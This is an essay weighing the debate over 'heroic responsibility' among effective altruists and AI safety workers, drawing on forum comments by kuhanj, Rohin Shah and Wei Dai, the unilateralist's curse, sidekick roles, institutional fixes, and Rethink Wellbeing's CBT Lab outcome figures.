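In 2025 a speaker who posts on the EA Forum as kuhanj told a retreat for organisers of university EA groups that the world would be much better if effective altruists felt more heroic responsibility. His reason was that he expects things to go badly if people carry on as they are. He pointed out that farms kill more than 70 billion land animals a year, and gave an estimate that 300 to 1,000 people work on AI for every one who works on making it safe. He said nobody has the job of correcting society's course, and he doubted that slightly larger donations or a few dozen more trained researchers would be enough.

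If the speaker is right about that, caution is also risky. He complained that the movement worries too much about plans that go wrong and too little about opportunities nobody takes. He wondered how much of this was a reaction to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of EA's biggest donors before he went to prison for fraud. The speaker condemned FTX's recklessness, but he thought the movement had thrown out ambition and urgency along with it. He wanted to bring those back, along with non-violence and hard limits on what people may do for a good cause.

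He also wanted people to enjoy the work. Early on he had felt so guilty about the lives he wasn't saving that he sometimes compared himself to a serial killer. He learned from meditation and talks by the teacher Rob Burbea to appreciate how good it is to care about others at all, and to be patient with his own failings. He had a practical reason too, since students are unlikely to join a group whose organisers are stressed and full of guilt.

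This is close to what Spencer Greenberg calls clean fuel, but quite different from Harry's speech, which the speaker had quoted with approval. Someone who forgives himself for falling short has accepted an excuse that Harry rejects. In the comments, the speaker said that he liked the passage but didn't really identify with heroic responsibility, or with the idea that everything is his fault. He tries to do whatever helps most, even if it doesn't seem to be his responsibility, while cooperating with others and staying within reasonable limits.

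One reader who had discussed the talk with a local group wanted this attitude for themselves but was less sure about encouraging it throughout EA. They had meditated for years without being transformed, and feared that people who took on the responsibility without finding the joy would burn out. They also suspected that people mostly get this disposition from their genes or early childhood, in which case EA would do better to recruit people who already have it.

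### Shah's objection

The main critic in the comments was Rohin Shah, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. He often takes on heroic responsibility himself but doesn't want to encourage it, because he thinks its track record is quite bad even excluding FTX. His side of the exchange also appears in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*.

His first complaint is that people take on more than they can handle. If 100 people each solve 1% of a problem, they solve all of it. If each of them tries to solve the whole problem and manages only 0.01%, the total is

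$$100\times 0.01\%=1\%$$

and 99% of the problem remains. He added that in practice he expects many of them to make things worse.

The conclusion depends on his assumption that a person who attempts everything achieves only a hundredth as much. If each of the 100 solved half a percent of the problem, together they would solve half of it. But a large loss is plausible, because a researcher who tries to cover technical work, the law and public opinion may never learn enough about any of them to be useful.

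Shah's arithmetic also assumes that his 100 ordinary workers cover 100 different parts of the problem. Suppose there are 100 equal parts and each person picks one at random, without checking what the others are doing. The share of the parts that at least one person picks will be, on average,

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100}\approx 63\%$$

So about 37 of the 100 parts go undone while several people duplicate one another's work. A few people who look for the gaps and fill them would help a great deal, even though nobody gave them that job. John Wentworth's post on the car dealership describes much the same failure, in which every department does its own work and the customer still has a faulty car. A public list of who is working on what would also help, without requiring anybody to feel responsible for all 100.

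Some problems can't be divided among people. If alignment depends on a single insight, and each of 100 researchers has an independent 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63%, so it makes sense for each of them to attempt the whole problem. But much of AI safety consists of testing models, drafting laws and running organisations, and people can share that work.

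Shah listed other mistakes that he thinks the ideal encourages. People leave a useful job because they can't see how it will solve everything, then move to a worse one. They cut corners that turn out to matter. They also undervalue conventional wisdom, including management, operations and maintenance, because it is harder to explain how good management might save the world than how a research breakthrough might. For example, a director makes this mistake when she is too busy trying to prevent extinction to decide who approves the conference budget, and she loses her events manager as a result.

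They also talk themselves into bad bets. Someone might say that a project is worth trying if it has even a 1% chance of preventing extinction, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%. With eight billion lives at stake, a 1% chance would save 80 million lives on average, while a 0.0001% chance would save 8,000. Enormous stakes are a poor guide to choosing a project because even the smaller number sounds like plenty. If our researcher could instead do a dull job that lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, she would save 80,000 lives on average, ten times as many. She can find this out only by comparing her options, not by asking whether a project might save the world.

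Shah conceded that somebody who reasoned well enough could, in principle, hold the ideal and avoid all of these errors. But he doesn't think people reason that well, so he would rather they leaned towards the normal way of doing things.

A commenter on Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's 2014 post had made a similar case about the bullies in chapter 75. The commenter argued that persuading McGonagall would take Harry less effort than his own dramatic schemes, and that she could correct him if he had misread the situation. If she cracked down on bullying, the effect would probably outlast Harry's time at the school. On this view, going to a teacher can work better than acting heroically, even when the goal is to protect the girls permanently.

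### What the speaker answered

The speaker thought that the opposite mistakes do more harm. He gave the example of billionaires who could do far more about poverty or AI risk but do little, which few people notice because the harm comes from inaction. He answered the complaint about cut corners by saying that he sees a lot of apathy, greed and laziness, and that these lead to worse outcomes. He also said, in response to the point about conventional wisdom, that plenty of well-off people never question ordinary norms about eating animals, giving money away or choosing a career.

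The speaker flatly doubted that people leave useful jobs for this reason. He had never heard of anyone who would take a job only if it could solve everything. Shah's comment gave no examples, so we have only one person's impression against another's. The speaker may also be taking the complaint too literally. A researcher could leave a good job because her work seemed too small next to extinction, without saying that her next job had to solve the whole problem.

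He said people are much more likely to choose a safe option than a riskier one that would do more good on average, because it is hard to spend years on something that will probably fail. He suspected this is why effective altruists give to proven health charities when lobbying for American health aid might achieve more. He admitted AI safety looks like an exception, but guessed many people choose it because it is interesting and has high status in the community, rather than because they have carefully worked out where they can do the most good.

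He then named two questions that he thought the disagreement depended on: how well things will go by default, and how easy it is to do good compared with causing harm. He is pessimistic about the default but fairly optimistic about doing good, because he thinks actions that seem good to common sense usually are. He also thinks clever schemes that strike ordinary people as wrong, such as committing fraud for a good cause, are usually wrong.

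The two may not differ much on the first crux. In another discussion, Shah wrote that a major failure of rationality is normal for anything that requires foresight. They seem further apart on the second. Shah has said it is quite plausible that much political action and movement building has done large harm, and that he feels similarly about particular pieces of AI safety research, though not about the field as a whole. If well-meant work in this area can easily backfire, getting people to do more of it, and faster, is much riskier than the speaker supposes.

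Shah readily agreed that the wider world would be better if it thought more like effective altruists, and said his advice was only for people already in the movement. The speaker called this a fair point, though he still thought that most self-described effective altruists don't put much weight on doing good when they choose jobs or donations. He accepted that going overboard can be a real problem for those who do.

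This concession matters a lot for AI safety because the speaker's main argument doesn't show that our researcher needs to take more responsibility. The billionaires and the apathetic public are good reasons to want people in general to take more, but she has already changed her career because of the problem.

His remedy for guilt doesn't answer the criticism either. Although blame causes much of the suffering, most of the bad work that Shah describes comes from trying to do everything at once. If she learned to enjoy her work and forgive herself, she would probably feel better, but she could still take on ten projects, neglect her staff and overrate her chances.

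### What the historical heroes had in common

We can't learn from famous successes how often heroic responsibility fails, because people who took on a huge problem and achieved nothing rarely get into the history books. The people the speaker cited as evidence that it works were all famous successes. They included Harriet Tubman, who kept going back to the American South to lead enslaved people to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who spent his fortune saving more than 1,000 Jews from the Holocaust.

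A commenter thought that the people who have done enormous good weren't reckless. The commenter's examples were the people who eradicated smallpox, who worked closely with others for years, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The speaker replied that Petrov is a poor example of caution because he acted fast, under great uncertainty, when he could easily have told himself that his job was to follow orders. The speaker also cited Chiune Sugihara, the Japanese diplomat who gave Jewish refugees visas against his government's instructions.

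Both of them have a point about Petrov. He took responsibility for something much larger than his role, but he did it by making one decision directly in front of him. Sugihara, similarly, could issue visas to the people waiting for them. Most AI safety researchers have no such direct way to act, so these men are a better model for an engineer who discovers that her company is about to release a dangerous model than for someone deciding how to spend the next ten years.

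### Wei Dai's reassessment

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime LessWrong contributor, worries about what happens when very powerful people adopt the ideal. In a short post reassessing it, he cited another user's observation that if many people take heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because it is easier to destroy than to help. He extended this concern to people with good values but biased beliefs.

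He thinks this is already happening. Several companies are racing to build superintelligent AI without the public's consent, and each thinks or claims it is justified because it is trying to save the world. He also gives the example of OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within a week. If Altman believed the board was getting in the way of OpenAI's mission, the ideal would seem to permit or even require him to fight it.

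Wei Dai allows that people at these companies may have reached an equivalent attitude without reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. He objects to spreading it because societies use boards, courts, informed consent and the separation of powers to protect themselves from bad values and mistaken beliefs. A person who must get the job done no matter what has a reason to ignore a board's decision, and those who praise her attitude will find it harder to criticise her when she does.

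Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a related problem that doesn't require anyone to be selfish. They imagine several people who each have the power to start a project that affects everyone, and who all care only about the common good. If each acts on her own judgment, the project will happen more often than it should. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of 20 people has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

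$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

When any one of 20 people can take a harmful action alone, it takes only one person who wrongly thinks the action is beneficial for it to happen, even if such mistakes are rare. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If a majority had to agree first, the action would almost never happen. Heroic responsibility makes the curse worse, because the one person who disagrees with the other 19 can't treat their refusal as an excuse for doing nothing.

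*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues instead that in most areas, people who act alone do far more good than harm, and that vague warnings about the curse only strengthen a natural tendency to defer. It says that where caution is necessary, as with sharing weapons technology, people already understand the danger well, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. This is persuasive about starting a charity or publishing an unpopular argument, but less so about superintelligent AI, because experts still disagree about the danger and, if Wei Dai is right, people who think they are saving the world are a large part of the cause.

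### Replies to Wei Dai

One reader answered that most people with a lot of power, including some heads of AI companies, are seeking power and influence, not taking responsibility for the world. Wei Dai asked how one could tell the difference, and whether it matters much if power corrupts most people whatever their intentions. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky, who named heroic responsibility, had once proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If Yudkowsky misapplied his own idea, Wei Dai wanted to know what went wrong and how others could avoid it.

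The reader didn't believe that power corrupts most people. They thought that someone who really feels responsible for a problem will keep working on it after others have given up, turn down money and prestige that don't help, and make sacrifices for ethical reasons, while someone who mainly wants power will switch to whatever cause is fashionable and work with anyone who has something to offer. But these signs could take decades to appear, and a board deciding whether to trust its chief executive can't wait that long.

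The reader replied that Yudkowsky's plan to build a friendly AI wasn't an obvious route to wealth or prestige when he was pursuing it. They distinguished between power to do almost anything, such as a billion dollars, and power over one specific thing, such as a Soviet missile-warning system. They argued that general power is more likely to damage its owner's judgment, because it attracts many more people who want to manipulate her. People who care about one problem will often prefer the specific kind, because they have no use for power over anything else. The reader also warned that a founder who comes to think her AI company is bad for the world can't simply shut it down, because somebody else will run it if she resigns.

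This is useful advice for a person who takes the ideal seriously. It suggests she should be suspicious of any plan to save the world that begins with making her rich or famous. But it doesn't remove Wei Dai's worry, because someone who wants power can still use the language of responsibility to justify taking it.

Another reader thought that anyone who uses the ideal to justify a race has misunderstood it. Yudkowsky has written a great deal about respecting moral rules even when the stakes are high, and the reader thought heroic responsibility obliges people to win without breaking those rules or fooling themselves. On this view, joining a doomed race to superintelligence would be close to the opposite. The reader also saw nothing heroic or sinister in a chief executive who fights for his job by legal and honest means, since most founders would do the same out of ordinary self-confidence.

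That last point weakens the example of Altman. It is less clear that it defends the ideal as a whole, because Harry's speech doesn't include the moral limits, and far more people have probably read the speech than the rest of Yudkowsky's writing on ethics. A third reader proposed adding an explicit rule against doing things that some sizeable group would consider very harmful on balance. Wei Dai called this untried and risky, and preferred to rely on existing institutions until someone could show that the new rule worked better. The third reader doubted that those institutions were doing much to restrain AI companies.

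Someone also objected that good people would gain nothing by giving up the ideal, because bad people wouldn't. Wei Dai replied that his warning was for good people, whom he wanted to stop weakening the norms that hold bad people back. Another reader joked that if all these would-be heroes were going to doom everyone, it must be up to the reader to stand against them. A founder who distrusts every existing AI company may reason the same way and conclude that she has to start a safer one, which adds another company to the race.

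It is hard to say how much the ideal has contributed to that race. The huge financial incentives the first reader mentioned, together with ordinary rivalry, might have produced much the same race without any talk of saving the world. The ideal could still matter as a justification if, for instance, it persuades a worried engineer to stay at a company she would otherwise leave. Wei Dai's argument is therefore a better reason for caution about powerful people than an explanation of what they have done. It has little relevance to a junior researcher who follows up on an unanswered safety report with people in her department, since she isn't overruling anybody.

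### Keeping the drive without the distress

In the 2026 discussion of Greenberg's survey, one commenter attributed both anxiety and hard work to a belief that the stakes are high. The commenter wanted to reduce the distress, and not only to recover lost productivity, but thought the shared cause made doing so difficult.

If the belief causes both distress and hard work, distressed people may tend to work harder even if the distress contributes nothing. An organisation that noticed this pattern could wrongly conclude that its staff need to be anxious to work hard.

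Easing someone's distress can increase or reduce the work she does, depending on whether the distress was hindering her or motivating her. Suppose our researcher's belief in the danger adds ten hours of useful work to her week, but anxiety takes away two of them. If she halves the anxiety and keeps the belief, she gains an hour. Now suppose a colleague does four extra hours because she believes in the danger and another six because she feels guilty. If she halves her guilt and nothing replaces it, she loses three hours.

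Both kinds of people seem to exist. About half of Greenberg's respondents said their psychological problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, so they sound like the researcher. The three people who told Nate Soares that his essays had broken their motivation sound more like the colleague. An employee of a nonprofit that runs therapy-based support groups for effective altruists said that, based on earlier groups, participants seemed to gain four to eight productive hours a week. That would be a large benefit, but she mentioned no comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and participants may have joined at a low point and improved anyway.

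Some of the distress may have causes other than the belief. If Zsolt Kelly Bene is right that insecure jobs account for a good part of it, funders could reduce the distress by offering longer contracts, without making anyone care less about extinction.

The commenter's argument is also about the belief that the stakes are high, which a person can hold without heroic responsibility. Our researcher could still think that AI may kill everyone and that she should look for gaps nobody else is filling, but stop thinking that she will be at fault if it does. She would still have the reasons that brought her into the field. The belief would still frighten her, but she might feel much less guilty.

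A colleague who is motivated by guilt might work less once she stops relying on it, at least until she finds another motive. Whether that is a loss depends on what she was getting done in those extra hours. She can check by comparing what she finishes in the weeks before and after the change. If the difference is small, the guilt wasn't adding much to her output.

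## Other roles, shared responsibility and psychological support

A researcher who works well only when she feels guilty may find it easier to change her situation than her motives. She could take a job where someone else makes the final decisions, share responsibility for the problem with people at other organisations, or get psychological help. She could do any of these and still believe that AI could kill everyone.

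### Sidekicks

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, the nurse who asked how Harry's rule could apply in a hospital, had long felt odd among rationalists because she wasn't ambitious. At a Center for Applied Rationality session in 2014, a speaker described having an "aura of destiny", which roughly meant seeing yourself as you will be in 25 years, after you have saved the world. Dixon-Luinenburg couldn't picture herself as ambitious and in charge. A friend asked whether she could be like Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose competence and loyalty are the reason Frodo succeeds.

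She wrote about this in *The Importance of Sidekicks*, which was on LessWrong by January 2015. People had told her she owed it to the world to become ambitious and strategic, and she had thought about leaving the community because of it. She granted that too few heroes may be trying to save the world, but she was sure that too few capable people were helping them.

A sidekick can let someone else choose the mission and make the hardest decisions. One man who replied to her described himself as competitive, driven and well paid, but said he would always rather be a prince than a king, because a prince doesn't carry the weight of the world.

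Yudkowsky endorsed the essay and apologised for any part he had played in making people focus too much on heroes. He wrote that "you need a lot of nonheroes per hero." He wanted to tell the nonheroes that they mattered, but didn't know how, and wondered if it was his place to say so when he hadn't made the same sacrifice.

*The Importance of Sidekicks* doesn't abandon heroic responsibility as clearly as his apology might suggest. Dixon-Luinenburg promises her future Frodo that she will stick by him whatever it takes and *make sure* he succeeds, which is close to what Harry asks of Hermione. Her friend Sarah Constantin added that Sam keeps the mission on course even when Frodo is ruining it. Such a sidekick lets someone else choose the mission but is still responsible for the result. Another reader often did logistical work because something important would otherwise not get done. This reader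 thought that was what Yudkowsky meant by heroic responsibility, and that Dixon-Luinenburg exemplified it better than anyone else they had met.

In 2025, a commenter on John Wentworth's post about the ideal made the same claim, arguing that people who don't want to be in charge still need to take heroic responsibility pretty often to be really valuable. The commenter's reason was that employers want to hand over a task, know it will get done, and not have to think about it again. Wentworth agreed that supporting staff like this are spectacularly valuable, but he thought most people who prefer a supporting role aren't like this.

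This seems right, and it also shows how the role could help. An events manager who takes heroic responsibility for a conference will chase the caterer, and then chase the director until he approves the budget. She is as persistent as Harry could wish, but her duty ends when the conference does. She also needs a director who welcomes such persistence. Another commenter warned that many business owners dislike it when employees take charge of things the owners want to control.

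Some of Dixon-Luinenburg's readers were alarmed by her essay, and one feared that people who see themselves as heroes would exploit people who see themselves as sidekicks. She replied that, in her limited experience, leaders are more often afraid of pushing their sidekicks too far. She admitted that she is always tempted to put too much of herself into a project, but compared resisting that temptation to learning to turn down overtime at the hospital.

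Another reader thought it healthy to work as somebody's assistant and stop thinking about the job at 6 pm, but unhealthy to *be* somebody's assistant and treat that person as a fantasy hero around the clock. Dixon-Luinenburg conceded that the second arrangement probably fails more badly. A third reader argued that sidekicks do better work if they feel some ownership of what their hero does, partly because they are then less likely to switch off at 6 pm. For our researcher, who already can't switch off, that effect would be a reason to prefer the ordinary job.

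She would also have to find a Frodo, a hero to support. One critic doubted that such heroes exist, and asked who people expect to find if they go looking for one. A researcher who gives her loyalty to a charismatic founder may feel less responsible for the outcome while helping him make it worse. Constantin's version of Sam offers some protection because he stands up to Frodo, but a sidekick who has to judge whether her hero is wrong has taken back part of the responsibility, and someone else still has to carry the rest as the hero.

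### Leaving the front lines

Our researcher could also move further from direct work on the problem. One LessWrong writer told people who were cramming technical knowledge about AI out of stress to stop. They could look after themselves first and then help in other ways, such as by relieving alignment researchers of distractions and burdens. The writer argued that people are responsible for results rather than effort, and that getting results may mean leaving direct work to others.

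This uses the ideal's concern with outcomes to give people permission to leave, so it may persuade someone who would ignore advice to be kind to herself. But the writer also would not deny that each reader was personally responsible for the destiny of the universe, and added that "we have no use for a broken tool." A commenter objected that people aren't tools and have limited power over extinction. The writer answered that many effective altruists already feel they must save the world alone, and that a harsh, utilitarian tone might reach them better than a cliché.

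It may well reach them, but someone who leaves for this reason will keep asking whether she is well enough to go back, and she may feel guilty about every pleasant week away. She would be freer if she followed another commenter's advice to stop thinking of her life as an epic drama, do what she thinks is necessary and not fret about it.

Neither the essay on sidekicks nor the advice to step back includes evidence about what happened to people who followed it. A simple study could ask researchers who moved into supporting roles, or left the field, how well they slept before the change and a year later. It would need to compare them with people who wanted to make the same change but couldn't, since a holiday or a new manager might have helped just as much.

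### Better institutions and shared work

One reply is that an organisation that needs heroes is badly designed. The office that lost the engineer's report about the cracked bridge could number every report, assign it to a named inspector, and alert his manager if he doesn't reply within two days. The engineer would then need to take only ordinary responsibility, and the bridge would be safe even if she fell ill.

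Heroism can also hide problems in how an organization works. A commenter under Wentworth's post observed that managers often don't understand the broken processes they oversee, so they don't notice when an employee gets something done in spite of those processes. If the engineer rescues her report every time, the office has no reason to change. The next engineer will have to do the same, or the bridge may fall down.

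Rohin Shah's complaint that management is undervalued is an argument of this kind. A writer who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office shared by people from many AI safety organisations, noticed something similar. Some senior people there were remarkably effective in emergencies but much less consistent about ordinary follow-through, and junior colleagues weren't always sure what these people expected of them. The writer wondered whether, when the stakes are high, people are rewarded for responding to emergencies and come to see setting clear expectations and giving useful feedback as beneath them. The writer added that programmes can easily count the thirty people they bring into the field, but find it hard to take credit for one who is still effective after five years because she had a decent manager.

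These impressions come from one building, and an organisation can be badly run even if nobody in it feels heroic. The ideal can also be compatible with good design. If nobody has the job of fixing the reporting system, it takes somebody with a little of Harry's attitude to fix it. The damage comes when that person is so busy carrying reports that she never fixes the system.

In the comments under *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, the speaker who had called for more heroic responsibility described responsibility as a helpful tool for social coordination that doesn't feel very "real" to him. On that view, people can divide it however gets the work done. Another of Wentworth's commenters quoted a stricter view from Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the American nuclear navy. Rickover held that you may share responsibility with others, "but your portion is not diminished,"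 and that if you can't point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, no one was really responsible.

Rickover's second point is good advice for anyone sharing a problem. If five researchers agree that they are all responsible for a faulty safety test, each may assume that another is repairing it. But if one agrees to repair it and another to check the repair in a month, the other three can stop thinking about it.

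A commenter in the 2026 EA Forum discussion of Spencer Greenberg's survey described industry working groups in another safety-critical field. When a safety problem affected several organisations, the people responsible for it at each one met regularly to compare observations and interpretations and work through technical questions, while taking care over commercial secrets. The meetings were not meant as emotional support, but the commenter later realised that they had also helped in that way, because the commenter no longer felt alone in trying to make sense of a difficult problem.

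Our researcher might benefit from this more than from being told that she isn't alone. If she has found that a safety test misses a dangerous kind of behaviour, she could learn at the next meeting that two other companies have seen the same thing and that one is already working on a better test. She would then have a factual reason to feel less responsible. The group would also give her a way to find out whether somebody else is handling the problem, which heroic responsibility doesn't provide.

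The group might find instead that nobody is handling the problem, or that everybody wants to fix it but none of their employers will delay a release. Its members would still be worried, but they could raise the matter together. A student or an independent researcher might not get into such a group. The commenter was asking whether AI safety has groups like this, and had only personal experience to suggest that they reduce stress.

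### Peer groups and their results

Of the proposals discussed here, only Rethink Wellbeing's support groups have published outcome data. The Dutch nonprofit, founded in 2023, mainly serves effective altruists, and in 2026 it planned to make AI safety one of its highest priorities. Its main programme, the CBT Lab, teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. For the winter of 2026–27, it offered small peer groups led by a trained volunteer, with 90-minute sessions every week for eight weeks and another in week 12. Participants also practise between sessions, which brings the total to four or five hours a week. The programme is free apart from a deposit of up to $200, which participants get back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys.

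The claim that participants gain four to eight productive hours a week resembles figures that the organisation had published earlier. After its first round in 2023, it reported a gain of five to nine hours among 42 people. For 2024, Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists’ impact* reports a gain of about eight hours and explains how the organisation calculated it. Participants worked an average of 2.7 more hours a week, and they rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation counted as another 5.2 hours:

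$$2.7+5.2=7.9\text{ hours a week}$$

About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from people's own estimates of how much more they got done in the same time. The rest comes from longer working hours, which may be a good sign in someone who had been too depressed to work but a bad one in someone who overworks until she collapses.

The calculation also leaves out 11 of the 59 people who started, because eight dropped out and three didn't complete the survey in week 12. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls to

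$$\frac{48\times 7.9}{59}\approx 6.4\text{ hours a week}$$

That is still a large gain, but without a control group nobody can say how much of it the programme caused. Suppose our researcher usually does 30 useful hours of work a week, but only 25 in a bad month. If she joins in a bad month and is back to normal twelve weeks later, she will report a gain of five hours a week even if the sessions did nothing.

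Rethink Wellbeing acknowledged this problem in 2023 and planned a randomised trial with about 150 people for the following year, but in 2024 participants chose between versions of the programme. The fullest account of the results is *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, a preprint by Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), some of whom help run Rethink Wellbeing. It had not yet been peer-reviewed. It covers 218 people who took the standard programme between 2023 and 2025. By week 12, their mental health symptoms had fallen by about half a standard deviation, and their productivity had risen by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations, depending on the year. Depression scores fell significantly in all three years, but anxiety scores fell significantly only in 2025, which is a little disappointing because anxiety is one of our researcher's main problems.

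Kuhlmeier and colleagues also compared 57 people in the standard programme with 43 who chose a version with less guidance and 37 who chose one based on a different therapy. People in the version with less guidance attended about half the sessions, compared with 81% in the standard one, yet the results at week 12 didn't differ reliably. People may need fewer sessions than the programme offers, or much of the improvement might have happened anyway. The groups were also small enough that the comparison could have missed a real difference, and their members may have differed from the start.

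The preprint describes its findings as preliminary observational evidence. Rethink Wellbeing is less careful in its invitation for the 2026–27 groups, which refers to a "controlled clinical trial" before explaining that it had no random assignment and no untreated group. The organisation argues that the improvements look similar to those in randomised trials of comparable programmes. That is mildly encouraging, and CBT generally has a good record, but people in those trials may also have improved partly with time.

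A proper test would be quite easy to run. More than 350 people applied in 2023 for a programme that 42 attended. If the organisation had drawn lots among the suitable applicants, it could have compared those who got a place with those who didn't. It could also make a random half of each year's participants wait three months. In one randomised trial that did this with a programme against burnout, the people who went first were 0.6 standard deviations less burnt out than those still waiting. The gap closed after the second group had taken the programme too, as one would expect if it worked.

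In 2023 a commenter asked whether the emphasis on productivity would make participants feel they had to show that they had become more productive, when pressure to be productive was already a common problem. The programme's manager answered that some effective altruists don't feel they deserve to look after themselves for their own sake, and that mentioning the benefit to others might ease their guilt. The sessions don't stress productivity, and they let people work on the belief that they have to be productive to have any worth.

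This is a sensible way to persuade our researcher to join, but if she keeps thinking of the group as a way to save more lives, she may feel she has failed when her output stays the same. None of the study's three main outcomes measured guilt or how responsible people felt for the world. Someone could therefore become less depressed and get more done while believing just as firmly that whatever happens is her fault.

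### Whether support is scarce

People who agree that there is a problem disagree about whether AI safety needs more therapists. The writer who posted Greenberg's figures on the EA Forum had found the existing directories not very helpful when looking for a therapist, and wanted a vetted, well-maintained network of clinicians who understand the field. Rethink Wellbeing reported in 2023 that 74% of effective altruists said their needs for mental support were unmet or only partly met, though it acknowledged that respondents might not be typical.

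A coach who had been involved in effective altruism for a decade reported receiving perhaps a dozen enquiries from the community, outside its conferences, in nearly five years of professional coaching. Fewer than half led to formal coaching. One online channel for coaches and therapists had 122 members, and the Mental Health Navigator directory listed 80 providers. The coach concluded that people needed support and professionals had the capacity to provide it, but that people weren't contacting them.

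Both could be right. A directory entry doesn't show whether a therapist has a free hour, takes a given patient's insurance or is licensed in her country. Many of the people in the channel may also be coaches, who can't treat depression, and the coach admitted not looking very hard for clients. A researcher who needs a therapist familiar with AI risk might therefore find nobody, even while several coaches are short of clients.

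Others may not know what support is available. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead said in 2026 that the organisation struggled to reach people who don't read the forums where it advertises. Some may know about the support but feel that, with the world at stake, they shouldn't spend an hour a week on themselves. More therapists would help only the people who can't find a suitable one. Those who feel undeserving might benefit more if their manager told them to attend therapy during working hours.

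Confidentiality may also make it harder to get psychological help. A LessWrong writer who wants more of this help for AI safety workers claimed that they can't discuss some of their work with an outside therapist, because of confidentiality agreements or because the information could be dangerous. A commenter asked whether any company forbids this, and warned against keeping all support inside the field, saying that it's a recipe for a cult when a person's colleagues are also her support group. Our researcher can probably describe her sleeplessness without describing the model that caused it, so an outside therapist could still help her a lot.

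Employers could pay for some of this. The writer who wanted a vetted network suspected that many AI safety organisations already offer good mental health benefits, but hadn't checked. The same writer suggested training managers and setting up informal support circles. People between fellowships have no employer, so employee benefits won't reach them. The writer advised grant applicants to ask for extra money for mental health, and named Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the EA Infrastructure Fund as possible funders of new projects. The EA Infrastructure Fund already pays for Rethink Wellbeing's free places.

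The writer guessed, using what they called fake math, that the field should be willing to pay millions of dollars for anything that cut the work lost to mental health problems by one percentage point. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. One per cent of about 1,100 full-time staff is the work of 11 people, which comes to $2.2 million a year if each costs $200,000. But this is only a reason to pay for something that works. Nobody has published evidence that directories, manager training or extra benefits reduce distress in AI safety, so a funder could easily spend the money and lose just as much work as before.

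### Family, partners and old friends

Support from friends and family costs much less, but joining the field can make it harder to keep. The writer at Constellation observed that a person in the San Francisco Bay Area can work, live, eat lunch and spend weekends with AI safety people. One resident on the same summer programme burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. The workload seemed to be only part of the reason. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and the housemates worked on AI too.

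In autumn 2026 the writer planned to lead a project on how AI safety work affects relationships, through SPAR, a programme that matches mentors with aspiring AI safety researchers. The team would interview people in the field about particular events, such as explaining a career change, moving to the Bay Area, or struggling to keep up an old friendship. Where possible, it would also interview their relatives, partners, friends and former colleagues, instead of asking AI safety workers to guess what those people think. The writer expected to produce a practical guide and a short summary of the findings.

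The plan distinguishes judgments about whether AI is dangerous from judgments about how people respond to the danger, because the two are easy to confuse. A mother may accept that AI is dangerous and still think her daughter is crazy to drop out of university over it. A former colleague may take the problem seriously but consider the organisations working on it amateurish. If our researcher hears both remarks as denial of the danger, she will probably conclude that outsiders can't understand her and turn to people who already agree.

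If she lost touch with the people who knew her before she worked on AI, she would lose more than their company. They can tell her that she has become harder to talk to, which newer friends can't notice. She can also check with them whether her reasoning makes sense to someone who doesn't share the field's assumptions. They won't always be right, but she has few other ways of finding out that she has taken on too much.

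The interviews could show how these changes happen, but not how common they are. The writer envisaged about twenty interviews, and accepted that most relationships may be fine and that other high-pressure fields may produce the same strains. The team will also have to reach many of the relatives and friends through the researchers, who are much more likely to suggest a sister they ring every week than a friend who has stopped returning their calls.
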